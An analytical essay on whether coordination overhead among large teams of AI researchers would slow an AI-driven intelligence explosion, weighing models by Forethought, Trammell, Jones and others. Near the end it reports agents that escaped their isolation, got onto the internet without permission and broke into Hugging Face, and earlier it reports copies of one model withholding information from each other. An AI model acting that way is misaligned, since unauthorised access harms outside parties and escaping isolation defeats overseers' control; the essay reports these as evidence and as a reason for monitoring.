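The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to early AGI labor, because a laboratory with a million AI researchers at about the level of a skilled person might still miss an idea that only an exceptional researcher would find.

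### Forethought's model

Forethought imagines that AI replaces every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The model gives the growth rate of software as

(*N*^λ × *s*)^α × *C*^(1−α) × *S*^(−β)

where *N* is the number of researchers, *s* is their speed, *C* is the computing power for experiments and *S* is the level of the software. The exponent α is the weight of researchers relative to computing power. The parallelization penalty applies only to the number of researchers, not to their speed.

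If α is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15. If λ were only 0.2, the total speedup would still be about 8, because λ doesn't affect the gain from faster thinking.

Forethought compared this result with other evidence, such as a survey of five AI researchers who expected total AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. The simulations assume that software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

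Growth after this jump depends on *r*, which equals αλ/β in this model. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raises it to about 4, mainly because better algorithms also make AI more capable. It then lowers the figure to 1.2 because computing power would stay fixed and many of the easier improvements would be gone. Several of these steps are guesses, including one that doubles *r* to allow for greater capability. Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 instead, which would lower the final value to about 1.0, the border between acceleration and steady growth.

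Software improvements also have a limit, since even the best algorithm needs a minimum amount of computing power to think like an expert. Forethought guesses that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching this limit. In the model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches it. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is in the middle of that range, *r* drops below 1 once training is about 70 times as efficient. Progress then begins to slow, though it remains much faster than before AI took over the research.

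Overall, Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a roughly 20% chance for ten years. The simulations leave out new chips, which would make progress faster, and any pauses for people to check that the AI is safe, which would make it slower. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Laboratories with fewer and slower researchers

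Greenblatt and Lifland use imaginary companies to judge how large the first jump would be. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI laboratory, with 4,000 researchers who have a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than the median at NormalCorp, who have one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers who have 50 years. Each company gets the same total computing power.

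They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. By the same reasoning, they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little faster, has to explain why returns drop off just above the size and speed of today's laboratories. They add that aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do could ask the same question about laboratories like ours.

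One possible explanation is that laboratories have already balanced their staff against their computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where cutting water to a hundredth of the usual amount greatly reduces the harvest but supplying a hundred times as much hardly increases it. They doubt that this matters much, because AI research kept advancing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, so today's balance is probably not special.

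Their answer is weaker if research is limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew along with computing power, so laboratories may never have been able to run many more such experiments.

To allow for poor coordination in very large teams, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that λ is 0.7 when a laboratory grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers but only 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Fifty times as many researchers then count for only 3.2 times as much, compared with 15 times if λ stayed at 0.7. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed and talent.

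### What a laboratory can use at once

With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can make research go arbitrarily fast. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. A robot factory won't become twice as productive in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join it. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

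Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let more research effort be useful at the same time. Effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = min(*R*, *P*)

*R* is the research effort available, and *P* is the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can keep only 50,000 usefully busy, it gets the work of 50,000. Adding another million researchers would not increase effective research, but better parallelization tools could increase it up to 20-fold. *P* therefore caps effective research at any given moment, though research can raise *P* over time.

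Trammell describes three cases, which are easier to see with numbers. Suppose *r* is 1.2. Each time algorithms double in efficiency, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. Because ideas have become harder to find, it needs 1.78 times as much effective research to keep growing at the same rate (2 to the power 1/*r*). Once *P* is the scarcer quantity, the outcome depends on how much it rises during the same doubling:

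- If *P* at least doubles, it soon stops being the constraint, and progress accelerates as the standard equation predicts.
- If *P* rises by between 1.78 and 2 times, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If *P* rises by exactly 1.78 times, technology grows at a constant exponential rate. This rate can be much higher than before AI took over, but it doesn't keep rising.

If *P* rises by less than that, growth slows. In this model, an explosion on fixed computing power still requires an *r* above 1, but that is no longer enough.

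History provides little evidence about *P*. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. If so, past growth rates reflect *R* and contain almost no information about how much research a laboratory could have used.

Even with unlimited chips, a laboratory could not try every possible model and keep the best. Trammell calculates that for a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, storing every version would take up a space too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. The laboratory therefore has to choose which experiments to run in parallel, and it uses the results of earlier ones to decide what to try next.

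*P* combines two different limits. One is the serial work in experiments. More chips allow more training runs at once but don't make each run shorter, as faster chips would. The other limit is coordinating thought, and only this one is coordination overhead. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's plans, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and fit their findings together.

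Trammell thinks that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a laboratory can use, because copies of an AI can share what they know so easily. Forethought guesses that exchanging internal states directly, instead of communicating in language, might increase what large teams of AIs can learn by a further factor of 3 to 10.

The size of this jump could matter more in the short run than how fast the tools improve afterward. Suppose a laboratory can use 100 times as many AI researchers as it has at first. Even if its tools never improve, the number of researchers must double almost seven times to reach that limit. That takes about 11 weeks at the median initial speed in Forethought's model, where software doubles roughly every 11 days. If *P* also rises 1.5-fold with each doubling, the laboratory reaches the limit only after 16 doublings,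 when it has 65,000 times as many researchers. But if it can use only twice its initial number and its tools don't improve, it reaches the limit after one doubling.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. The number of agents that can usefully work together can jump quickly when people improve the tools and the models, as it did when a thousand agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. But those agents had a known argument to follow and a list of statements to divide among themselves, which researchers looking for a new algorithm don't have.

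Research can also speed up without more researchers if each copy gets smarter, and *P* does not restrict that. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than a human team, which would raise *P*.

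Trammell proposes testing this on a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would give the problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents for a fixed period and look for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how far that point moves.

The experiment would have to separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, because a team of 1,000 that makes more progress than a team of 10 will also run into harder problems. Recording how long each team takes to reach the same milestones would help. Even then, the results might be too optimistic for the largest models, because a small model trains quickly and the agents would spend less time waiting.

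### Coordination or computing power

Two laboratories can get the same benefit from extra researchers for different reasons. Suppose that one has a severe coordination problem (λ = 0.6) and gives researchers and computing power equal weight. The other coordinates well (λ = 0.9), but researchers have a weight of only a third and computing power has two thirds. In Forethought's formula, progress speeds up by these amounts:

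| Change | Poor coordination | Heavy need for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers | 23% | 23% |
| Researchers who think twice as fast | 41% | 26% |
| Twice the computing power for experiments | 41% | 59% |

You can't identify a laboratory just from knowing that doubling its researchers speeds up progress by 23%. Data from the past decade doesn't help much, because staff and computing power grew together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

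Indirect evidence conflicts on how much computing power matters. In interviews for a forecast that Forethought cites, researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which gives computing power a weight of about 0.22. Spending suggests a much larger weight. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, which leaves a weight of around two thirds for computing power.

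Whether progress accelerates can depend on which of these figures is right. If the language-model estimate of *r*, 1.89, measures the combined return to researchers and computing power, then the return to researchers alone is 1.47 with the weight from the interviews and 0.63 with the weight from spending. With the same coordination overhead, only the first would produce an explosion on fixed hardware.

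The formula could also be wrong to assume that more thinking can always partly make up for a lack of experiments. If each new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers will eventually add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. There has been one attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments.

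Cunningham and colleagues report that new algorithms have so far helped large training runs more than small ones. A laboratory with fixed computing power might therefore gain less from new algorithms than the historical record suggests, however well its researchers work together. But laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips each year, and they might find different algorithms if their supply of chips were fixed.

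The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI workers instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

A laboratory can run AI researchers faster without changing their number, which it can't do with human teams, so it can compare the effects of speed and number. If doubling the researchers' speed helps much more than doubling their number, coordination is probably an important limit. If neither helps much, the cause is more likely a shortage of computing power or the time that experiments take.

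Some laboratories may already have useful data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Researchers could learn more about λ from records of what the laboratory achieved during such a surge than from decades of steady growth, if they can separate the effect of more agents from the effect of better ones.

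## Whether coordination limits support the arguments for a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff is one in which many years pass between near-human AI and very large effects on the economy. Coordination overhead suggests a simple argument for expecting one:

1. Early AGI labor arrives mainly as more workers.
2. Coordination overhead rises with the number of workers.
3. The management changes that would lower the overhead take years.
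4. Therefore output rises slowly, whatever the AI can do.

AI workers will probably arrive in large numbers, but AI companies can also make each worker faster or better without adding links between workers. In many of the human and AI teams researchers have measured, coordination overhead rose with team size, though usually not enough to stop added workers from contributing something. The evidence is mixed on how quickly management changes take effect. Factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, while Indian textile plants improved within a year of getting help from consultants.

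Even if the premises are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because output can grow quickly despite falling returns. If doubling a team adds only 10% to its output, as in the most pessimistic study of open-source software, a workforce that grows tenfold in a year still produces 37% more. For output to grow by only 3%, each doubling would have to add less than 1%.

Falling returns are therefore too weak to support the argument. It holds only if there is a step that extra AI workers cannot speed up, such as human review, or a long wait before organizations can use the workers. The best-known defenders of a slow takeoff describe such steps and waits, but they attribute these only partly to coordination.

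### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the later stages may remain as slow as before even if AI capabilities improve suddenly.

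In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that having access to a technology is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a change to the product was enough to shorten that delay. Their example of air traffic control is harder to dismiss, because it still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious to everyone.

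Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed case is about programmers. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) describes software work as a sandwich. People decide what to build, execute the plan, then deliver a product they are accountable for. AI has shortened the middle layer, execution. Deciding and delivering still take time, and both require people who understand the code, the business and its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

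By Amdahl's law, these two figures fit a process in which writing code used to take about 26% of the time. Making coding instantaneous would raise releases only 36% above the original level. The 26% estimate is consistent with other studies they mention, in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. However, the number of releases may understate the gain, because developers wrote about six times as much code per release and some of the extra code was presumably useful.

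Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI will not remove the two outer layers. When AI can make a decision, every competitor can delegate it, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. This is a good reason to expect software engineers to keep their jobs, the essay's main subject, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth. If every supplier of hospital software delegates the same decisions to AI, hospitals still get more software even though no supplier gains an advantage over the others.

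The argument about accountability is stronger. Teams have to answer for what they deliver, and society can use laws and norms to keep people responsible even if AI becomes reliable enough to work alone. This limit could last however capable AI becomes, but only because people choose to keep it, and they might choose differently for a scheduling app than for an air traffic control system.

In November, two months after AI agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change would limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI capabilities would. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

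That distinction fits the evidence on large AI teams, whose clearest successes were a compiler and proofs that a computer could check. But the agents' papers may have failed because the agents were not good enough researchers, rather than because of coordination problems. If so, a better model could change the result without any change in organization.

Their position also leaves room for faster change. Kapoor and colleagues call bottlenecks only the "starting point" of analysis. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, the next question is how to make the trials faster. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research.

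### Clancy's billion little bottlenecks

In the 2023 Asterisk debate, the economist Matt Clancy gave advanced AI a 10% to 20% chance of causing explosive growth. The debaters defined explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, for a decade or more. If income per person grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, it would rise as much in ten years as it otherwise would in about 90.

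Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to make AI take over tasks more slowly. Robots may not be good enough, or a raw material may be scarce. It takes time for crops to grow and for diseases to progress in a trial. Audiences want to see live musicians, voters may want human judges, builders need permits, and plumbers need licenses. A different obstacle can slow each industry, so no single one has to be decisive. If an industry has no such obstacle, its product becomes cheap and soon makes up only a small part of the economy.

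Very little of this is coordination overhead. Even if all the workers shared one mind, crops would grow no faster and builders would still need permits. Unwritten knowledge comes closest. Clancy suggests that AI may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded how to do them. Zero-sum competition would also disappear if everyone shared one mind, since rival advertisers would no longer use AI to cancel out each other's efforts. But that waste comes from conflicting interests and would exist even if each company's AI workers coordinated perfectly.

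Clancy could therefore be right about growth even if a million AI agents can work together with no coordination overhead. A thousand agents finishing a proof in a day is weak evidence against Clancy's view, and a shortage of permits or robots is no evidence that AI workers coordinate badly.

Tamay Besiroglu, the other debater, replied that hard-to-automate tasks would probably delay explosive growth instead of preventing it. Gains in the other tasks would build up in the meantime, and output would jump when AI could do the hard ones too. Clancy agrees that society may steadily overcome many bottlenecks, but thinks that new ones will appear and that the industries AI helps least will come to dominate the economy.

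### When the slowest step sets the pace

Clancy's argument is a version of the weak-link, or O-ring, argument. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. This inspired the economist Michael Kremer's model, in which one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Timothy Taylor's blog, The Conversable Economist, applies the same idea to speed. A car can go only as fast as its weakest parts allow, even if other parts could cope with 300 miles an hour.

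Suppose a new feature for the hospital-software company takes 100 days from the first idea to daily use, and design, programming and testing take 90 of those days. If AI makes those three steps instantaneous but the other ten days remain, the process becomes ten times as fast, and even a perfect programmer could not make it any faster.

How much of this limit comes from coordination depends on what fills the ten days. Explaining the old code to the AI workers, waiting for a manager's approval and fitting the feature into the rest of the product are mostly coordination. A trial on a ward is physical, a review by the hospital's lawyers is legal, and asking the nurses to choose between two designs is human work. This is how fast the process would become if the company also eliminated all the coordination:

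| Days of coordination among the last ten | Speed compared with the original process |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 times |
| 3 | 14 times |
| 5 | 20 times |
| 9 | 100 times |

Nobody has measured these shares for a typical company. Coordination is probably a minor part of what remains for a feature that needs a ward trial, but it could be nearly all of it for a change to the company's internal tools, which needs no trial and no lawyer.

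The example also assumes that the ten days stay the same. If 10,000 AI workers swamp the managers with proposals, three days of coordination could become 13. A feature would then take 20 days, and the process would be only five times as fast as before. Most of the obstacles on Clancy's list don't grow this way. Wheat, for example, takes just as long to ripen however many AI workers there are, while coordination overhead can grow as more are added.

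On the other hand, output could grow more than tenfold even if each feature can be finished only ten times faster. Suppose the employees work on the feature for only two of the remaining ten days and wait for the other eight. They can start on other features while they wait. Each feature used to take 92 days of their work and now takes two, so they could finish 46 times as many in a year, as long as hospitals want that many features and have enough wards to test them.

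### Benjamin Jones's model of research

A company can also speed up a slow step by putting more people or money into it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a model of research with a fixed budget. Research consists of many tasks, and progress depends on all of them. If AI does some of the tasks instantly and at no cost, research speeds up by a factor of

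(1/*u*)^(1 − 1/θ)

where *u* is the share of spending that used to go to all the other tasks. The number θ, which is negative in this model, describes the strength of the bottlenecks. The further it is below zero, the less a gain in one task can make up for slowness in another. Jones considers −1 typical of research, which makes the exponent 2.

If θ is −1 and the tasks that AI does not do initially receive a tenth of the spending, research becomes 100 times as fast, compared with ten times in the hospital example. The first factor of ten is the same as in that example. The second comes from moving the whole budget to the remaining tasks, which multiplies their funding by ten.

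About two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on labor. The rest pays for equipment, buildings and materials, which the model treats as tasks for machines. On these assumptions, Jones's formula gives the following results:

| Tasks that AI does instantly and at no cost | Share of spending on other tasks | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
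| All existing machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, no matter how well it does them. An AI that is infinitely good at a few tasks is therefore much less useful than one that is fairly good at nearly everything.

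The figures for the most capable AI are upper bounds, because AI cannot replace every microscope and building. If half of nonlabor spending still goes to equipment and buildings that don't improve, automating 90% of human tasks makes research 18 times as fast instead of 225 times.

The estimate of θ comes from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Jones on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They compared teams of people with different abilities, so applying the result to infinitely capable machines is a big extrapolation. As further evidence, Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

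Whether coordination limits support the case for a slow takeoff depends on the field. Early AGI labor can, by definition, do most cognitive jobs, and Jones expects that sufficiently capable AI could greatly accelerate pure mathematics and software design, where almost all tasks are cognitive. Drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly because they depend on experiments.

The model mostly leaves out coordination. It has no overhead that rises with the number of workers, and it lets a laboratory move its budget to new tasks at once. A real laboratory would have to retrain or hire people first, so it might reach the same research speed a few years later. The model does include checking as one of the tasks. Jones suggests that AI able to verify its own work could take on more tasks and need less human checking.

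Even if research speeds up, a second set of bottlenecks limits how much the output of the whole economy rises. For example, very cheap solar cells don't make it easier to build a house. The Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which total output rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

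That figure depends heavily on the assumed strength of the bottlenecks. In a standard weak-link formula, where a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks, output rises by 19% if θ is −4 and by 100% if θ is −1 when half the inputs stop being a constraint and no resources shift to the slow tasks. If the economy can then move the freed resources to the other half, output reaches four times its original level when θ is −1. Because these gains range from 19% to 300%, the weak-link argument is of little use for predicting growth until somebody measures the bottlenecks.

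Charles Jones also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification and a 100-million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s. This is good evidence that one technology can improve enormously without raising the growth rate. It is weaker evidence that AI able to do most cognitive jobs would leave the growth rate unchanged, because computers took over a much smaller share of the work.

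### Where coordination would slow AI most

Coordination limits best support the arguments for a slow takeoff in old organizations where much of what people know is unwritten and mistakes take months to appear. Suppose a hospital wants AI workers to decide when patients can go home. The nurses know which families can look after a sick relative, and the doctors, social workers and insurers each control part of the decision. If the AI sends people home too early, some of them will return weeks later, and it will be hard to tell which decisions were wrong. Another thousand AI workers would do little to help the hospital learn any of this sooner.

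The hospital's software supplier has an easier job. It can test most of its code automatically, and a new competitor can start without the supplier's old approval meetings. If coordination is the main obstacle, AI should spread quickly through work that is new, well documented and easy to check, and slowly through hospitals and government offices. The weak-link argument then helps explain why rapid progress in the first kind of work might not raise the economy's total output very much.

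But people mean very different things by "slow". An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow tenfold. If bottlenecks limited the total gain from AI to a factor of ten, and the economy took 30 years to achieve it, growth would average 8% a year. That would be slow compared with an explosion over a few months, but far faster than growth in any rich country today.

Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about much smaller gains. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times without the increase.

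A delay is even weaker evidence about how much AI can eventually do, because a company loses output only until it catches up. A three-year delay matters a lot for a two-year forecast but very little for a 20-year one.

Forecasters who disagree about the speed of AI progress now often disagree about a fairly short period. In a discussion reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so even on his slower forecast, firms would have about 14 years to reorganize around AI.

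## Whether the arguments for a fast takeoff overcome coordination limits

The argument for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from near-human ability to very large effects within months or a few years, doesn't require AI teams to coordinate perfectly. A laboratory can get more from its AI workers without adding much coordination overhead by copying workers that already know the job, running fewer of them at higher speed, or giving them better judgment. AI may also find better ways to organize AI workers.

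### Copying workers and managers

In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job, including management. Such a company could copy its best engineer, including that engineer's skills and unwritten knowledge, or a whole team that works well together. Patel suggests replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so that the same judgment guides every product.

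Copying AGI workers would avoid most of the time that Brooks's programmers lost to training newcomers. It could also reduce misunderstandings and conflicts of interest, because copies start with the same knowledge and aims. But copies don't always cooperate. In the tests by Yadav and colleagues, o3 agents withheld information from each other even though they were all copies of one model.

Copies also stop being identical once they start work. Suppose each of 10,000 workers learns enough in a day to fill one page. If everyone has to know everything, each worker must read 10,000 pages a day. Patel proposes a central AI that takes in what all the copies have learned, through written summaries, direct exchange of internal states or changes to its weights. An AI can easily read 10,000 pages once, but working out which pages contradict each other and which should change somebody else's plans is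 harder. That work is a large part of what managers do now.

Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay reports no tests. He also acknowledges that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. Ten thousand AI copies could agree on a bad product within minutes, but the company might not learn it was bad until customers left.

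### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies share blind spots as well as skills. Suppose a problem needs an unusual idea, and each researcher has a 2% chance of thinking of it. Among 100 researchers who think independently, the chance that at least one has the idea is 87%. If 100 copies all think alike, the chance is still 2%.

Something similar happens when copies pool their estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average estimate of *N* copies is only as accurate as the average from this many independent workers:

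*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to 9.9 independent workers, and a million copies to 10. This limit is real, but it applies only to the accuracy of a shared judgment, such as a forecast of which night-shift rota nurses would accept. It did not limit the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, because they could work on different statements and had a computer to catch their mistakes.

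A company can make its copies less alike by giving them different instructions, data or training, or by mixing models from several developers. If ρ falls to 0.01, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. But workers who know different things have more to explain to each other, so the company loses some of the benefit of using copies.

### Fewer and faster workers

A laboratory can also use its computing power to run fewer copies at higher speed. Ten copies that think 100 times as fast as normal do as much thinking in a day as 1,000 copies at normal speed. They have much less to coordinate, since they form only 45 pairs instead of 499,500.

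If the parallelization penalty λ is applied as in Forethought's model, research effort is the number of copies raised to the power λ, multiplied by their speed. When λ is 0.4, a thousand copies at normal speed provide about 16 units of effort, while ten copies running 100 times as fast provide about 250.

| λ | 1,000 copies, normal speed | 10 copies, 100 times as fast | 1 copy, 100 times as fast |
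|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 158 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 251 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 501 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 794 | 100 |

The worse the coordination, the more the laboratory gains by running fewer, faster copies. Switching from 1,000 normal-speed copies to ten fast ones multiplies effort by 16 if λ is 0.4, but only by 1.6 if λ is 0.9.

Defenders of a fast takeoff have argued that a severe parallelization penalty would make the arrival of AGI more dramatic. Laboratories can hire more human researchers but can't make them think 100 times as fast. If hiring has been a poor way to speed up research, a laboratory that can suddenly use faster researchers should see a large jump in progress. If the penalty is mild (λ is high), adding copies works well anyway.

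They also argue that estimates from human research exaggerate the penalty AI would face. When spending on a field doubles, salaries rise, so the number of researchers less than doubles. If salaries rise by 20%, doubled spending pays for only 67% more researchers, and measuring research effort by spending gives a λ of 0.59 when the true value is 0.8. A growing field may also have to hire less able people, whereas all copies of an AI are equally able.

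I find no flaw in the arithmetic, but the argument works only if speed is affordable and thinking is what holds research back.

Running copies faster takes more compute for the same amount of thinking, because chips run a model most efficiently when they serve many copies at once. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected a leading laboratory in 2027 to be able to run 200,000 AI researchers at about 400 tokens a second each. They thought it might run a smaller number at up to 2,000 tokens a second on specialized chips. If high speed makes each unit of thinking take ten times as much compute, the laboratory in the example can run one fast copy instead of ten. That copy still produces more than 1,000 normal ones if λ is 0.4, but not if λ is 0.7.

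Experiments also take time to run, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Suppose a researcher spends a day planning an experiment, which then runs for a day. Thinking 100 times as fast shortens the cycle from two days to just over one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train each new generation of AI as the two major obstacles to an explosion. Current training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Laboratories could shorten the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training, though nobody knows how much time this could save.

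These limits reduce the value of speed without removing it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that even if adding researchers did nothing, making the same researchers faster would have to help somewhat. In the two-day cycle, faster researchers run nearly twice as many experiments.

### Better judgment about what to try

Suppose one in 20 of a laboratory's experiments leads to an improvement. If better judgment raises that to one in 10, progress doubles with the same researchers and chips. This judgment, which AI researchers call research taste, includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

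Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two of these skills in *TasteVal* in October 2026. They created eight AI research tasks and gave each participant 40 hours on one H100 AI chip. Each participant, a person or an AI model, decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coder ran them for everyone, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them tried each task, and only the best human attempt counted.

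The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

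But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. A quantity that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, compared with about 1.8-fold for one that doubles every 14.6 months. The two measures have different units, so neither trend refutes the other, but a forecast that uses only the compute multiplier relies on the faster one.

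The tasks were also easier than leading AI research in some important ways, because they had fast, reliable scores and someone else had already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck, whereas the best experts did so routinely.

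None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either, which makes this weaker evidence against the models. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods.

The test's main limitation as evidence about coordination is that each attempt had one researcher running one experiment at a time. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 can replace an expert on such a task, but 1,000 copies of it might all choose the same experiment. The test therefore supports the claim that better judgment raises output without more workers, but it does not show how much of that gain a large laboratory would keep.

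Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model of when AI research sustains its own acceleration. In the model, fully automated research sustains its acceleration across most of the plausible range of one key parameter, the return to better researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Even excellent AI judgment may therefore not be enough to sustain the acceleration while people do a large part of the work.

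### AI that improves its own coordination

AI could also do research on how to organize AI workers. In Trammell's model for Epoch AI, a growing workforce stays fully useful only if the methods for organizing it improve at least as fast as it grows. If the workforce doubles every two months, those methods would have to handle at least 64 times as many workers after a year.

Overcoming coordination limits during a fast takeoff requires better coordination methods to stay about as easy to find as teams get larger. It also requires quick tests of those methods. If it takes six months to learn whether a new method works, the workforce will have grown eightfold by then, and the laboratory may be using a different model.

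Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one trip around a feedback loop takes the generation time. Many models of AI progress contain a singularity, a date at which the curve rises to infinity. Ord shows that this cannot happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every round takes a month, there are only 12 improvements a year, however large each one is. The same reasoning applies to improvements in coordination methods.

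A laboratory could test ways of organizing proof-writing agents in hours, but would need much longer to find out whether a new way of running 10,000 workers produces better hospital software. AI may therefore improve its coordination fastest in mathematics and programming, and much of AI research is programming.

There is already some evidence that agents can organize themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other. Although nobody had given them a method for working together, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But the incident is also a reason to restrict and monitor what agents tell each other, which would add to coordination overhead. And at Cursor, people rather than agents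 found an arrangement that let hundreds of agents work on one program.

### How AI 2027 treats extra workers

Forecasts of a fast takeoff include coordination losses, though mostly as rough guesses. In the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine AI that does all the coding at a leading laboratory. They estimate that coding would become about 100 times as fast but AI progress only about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time and people would still decide which ones to run.

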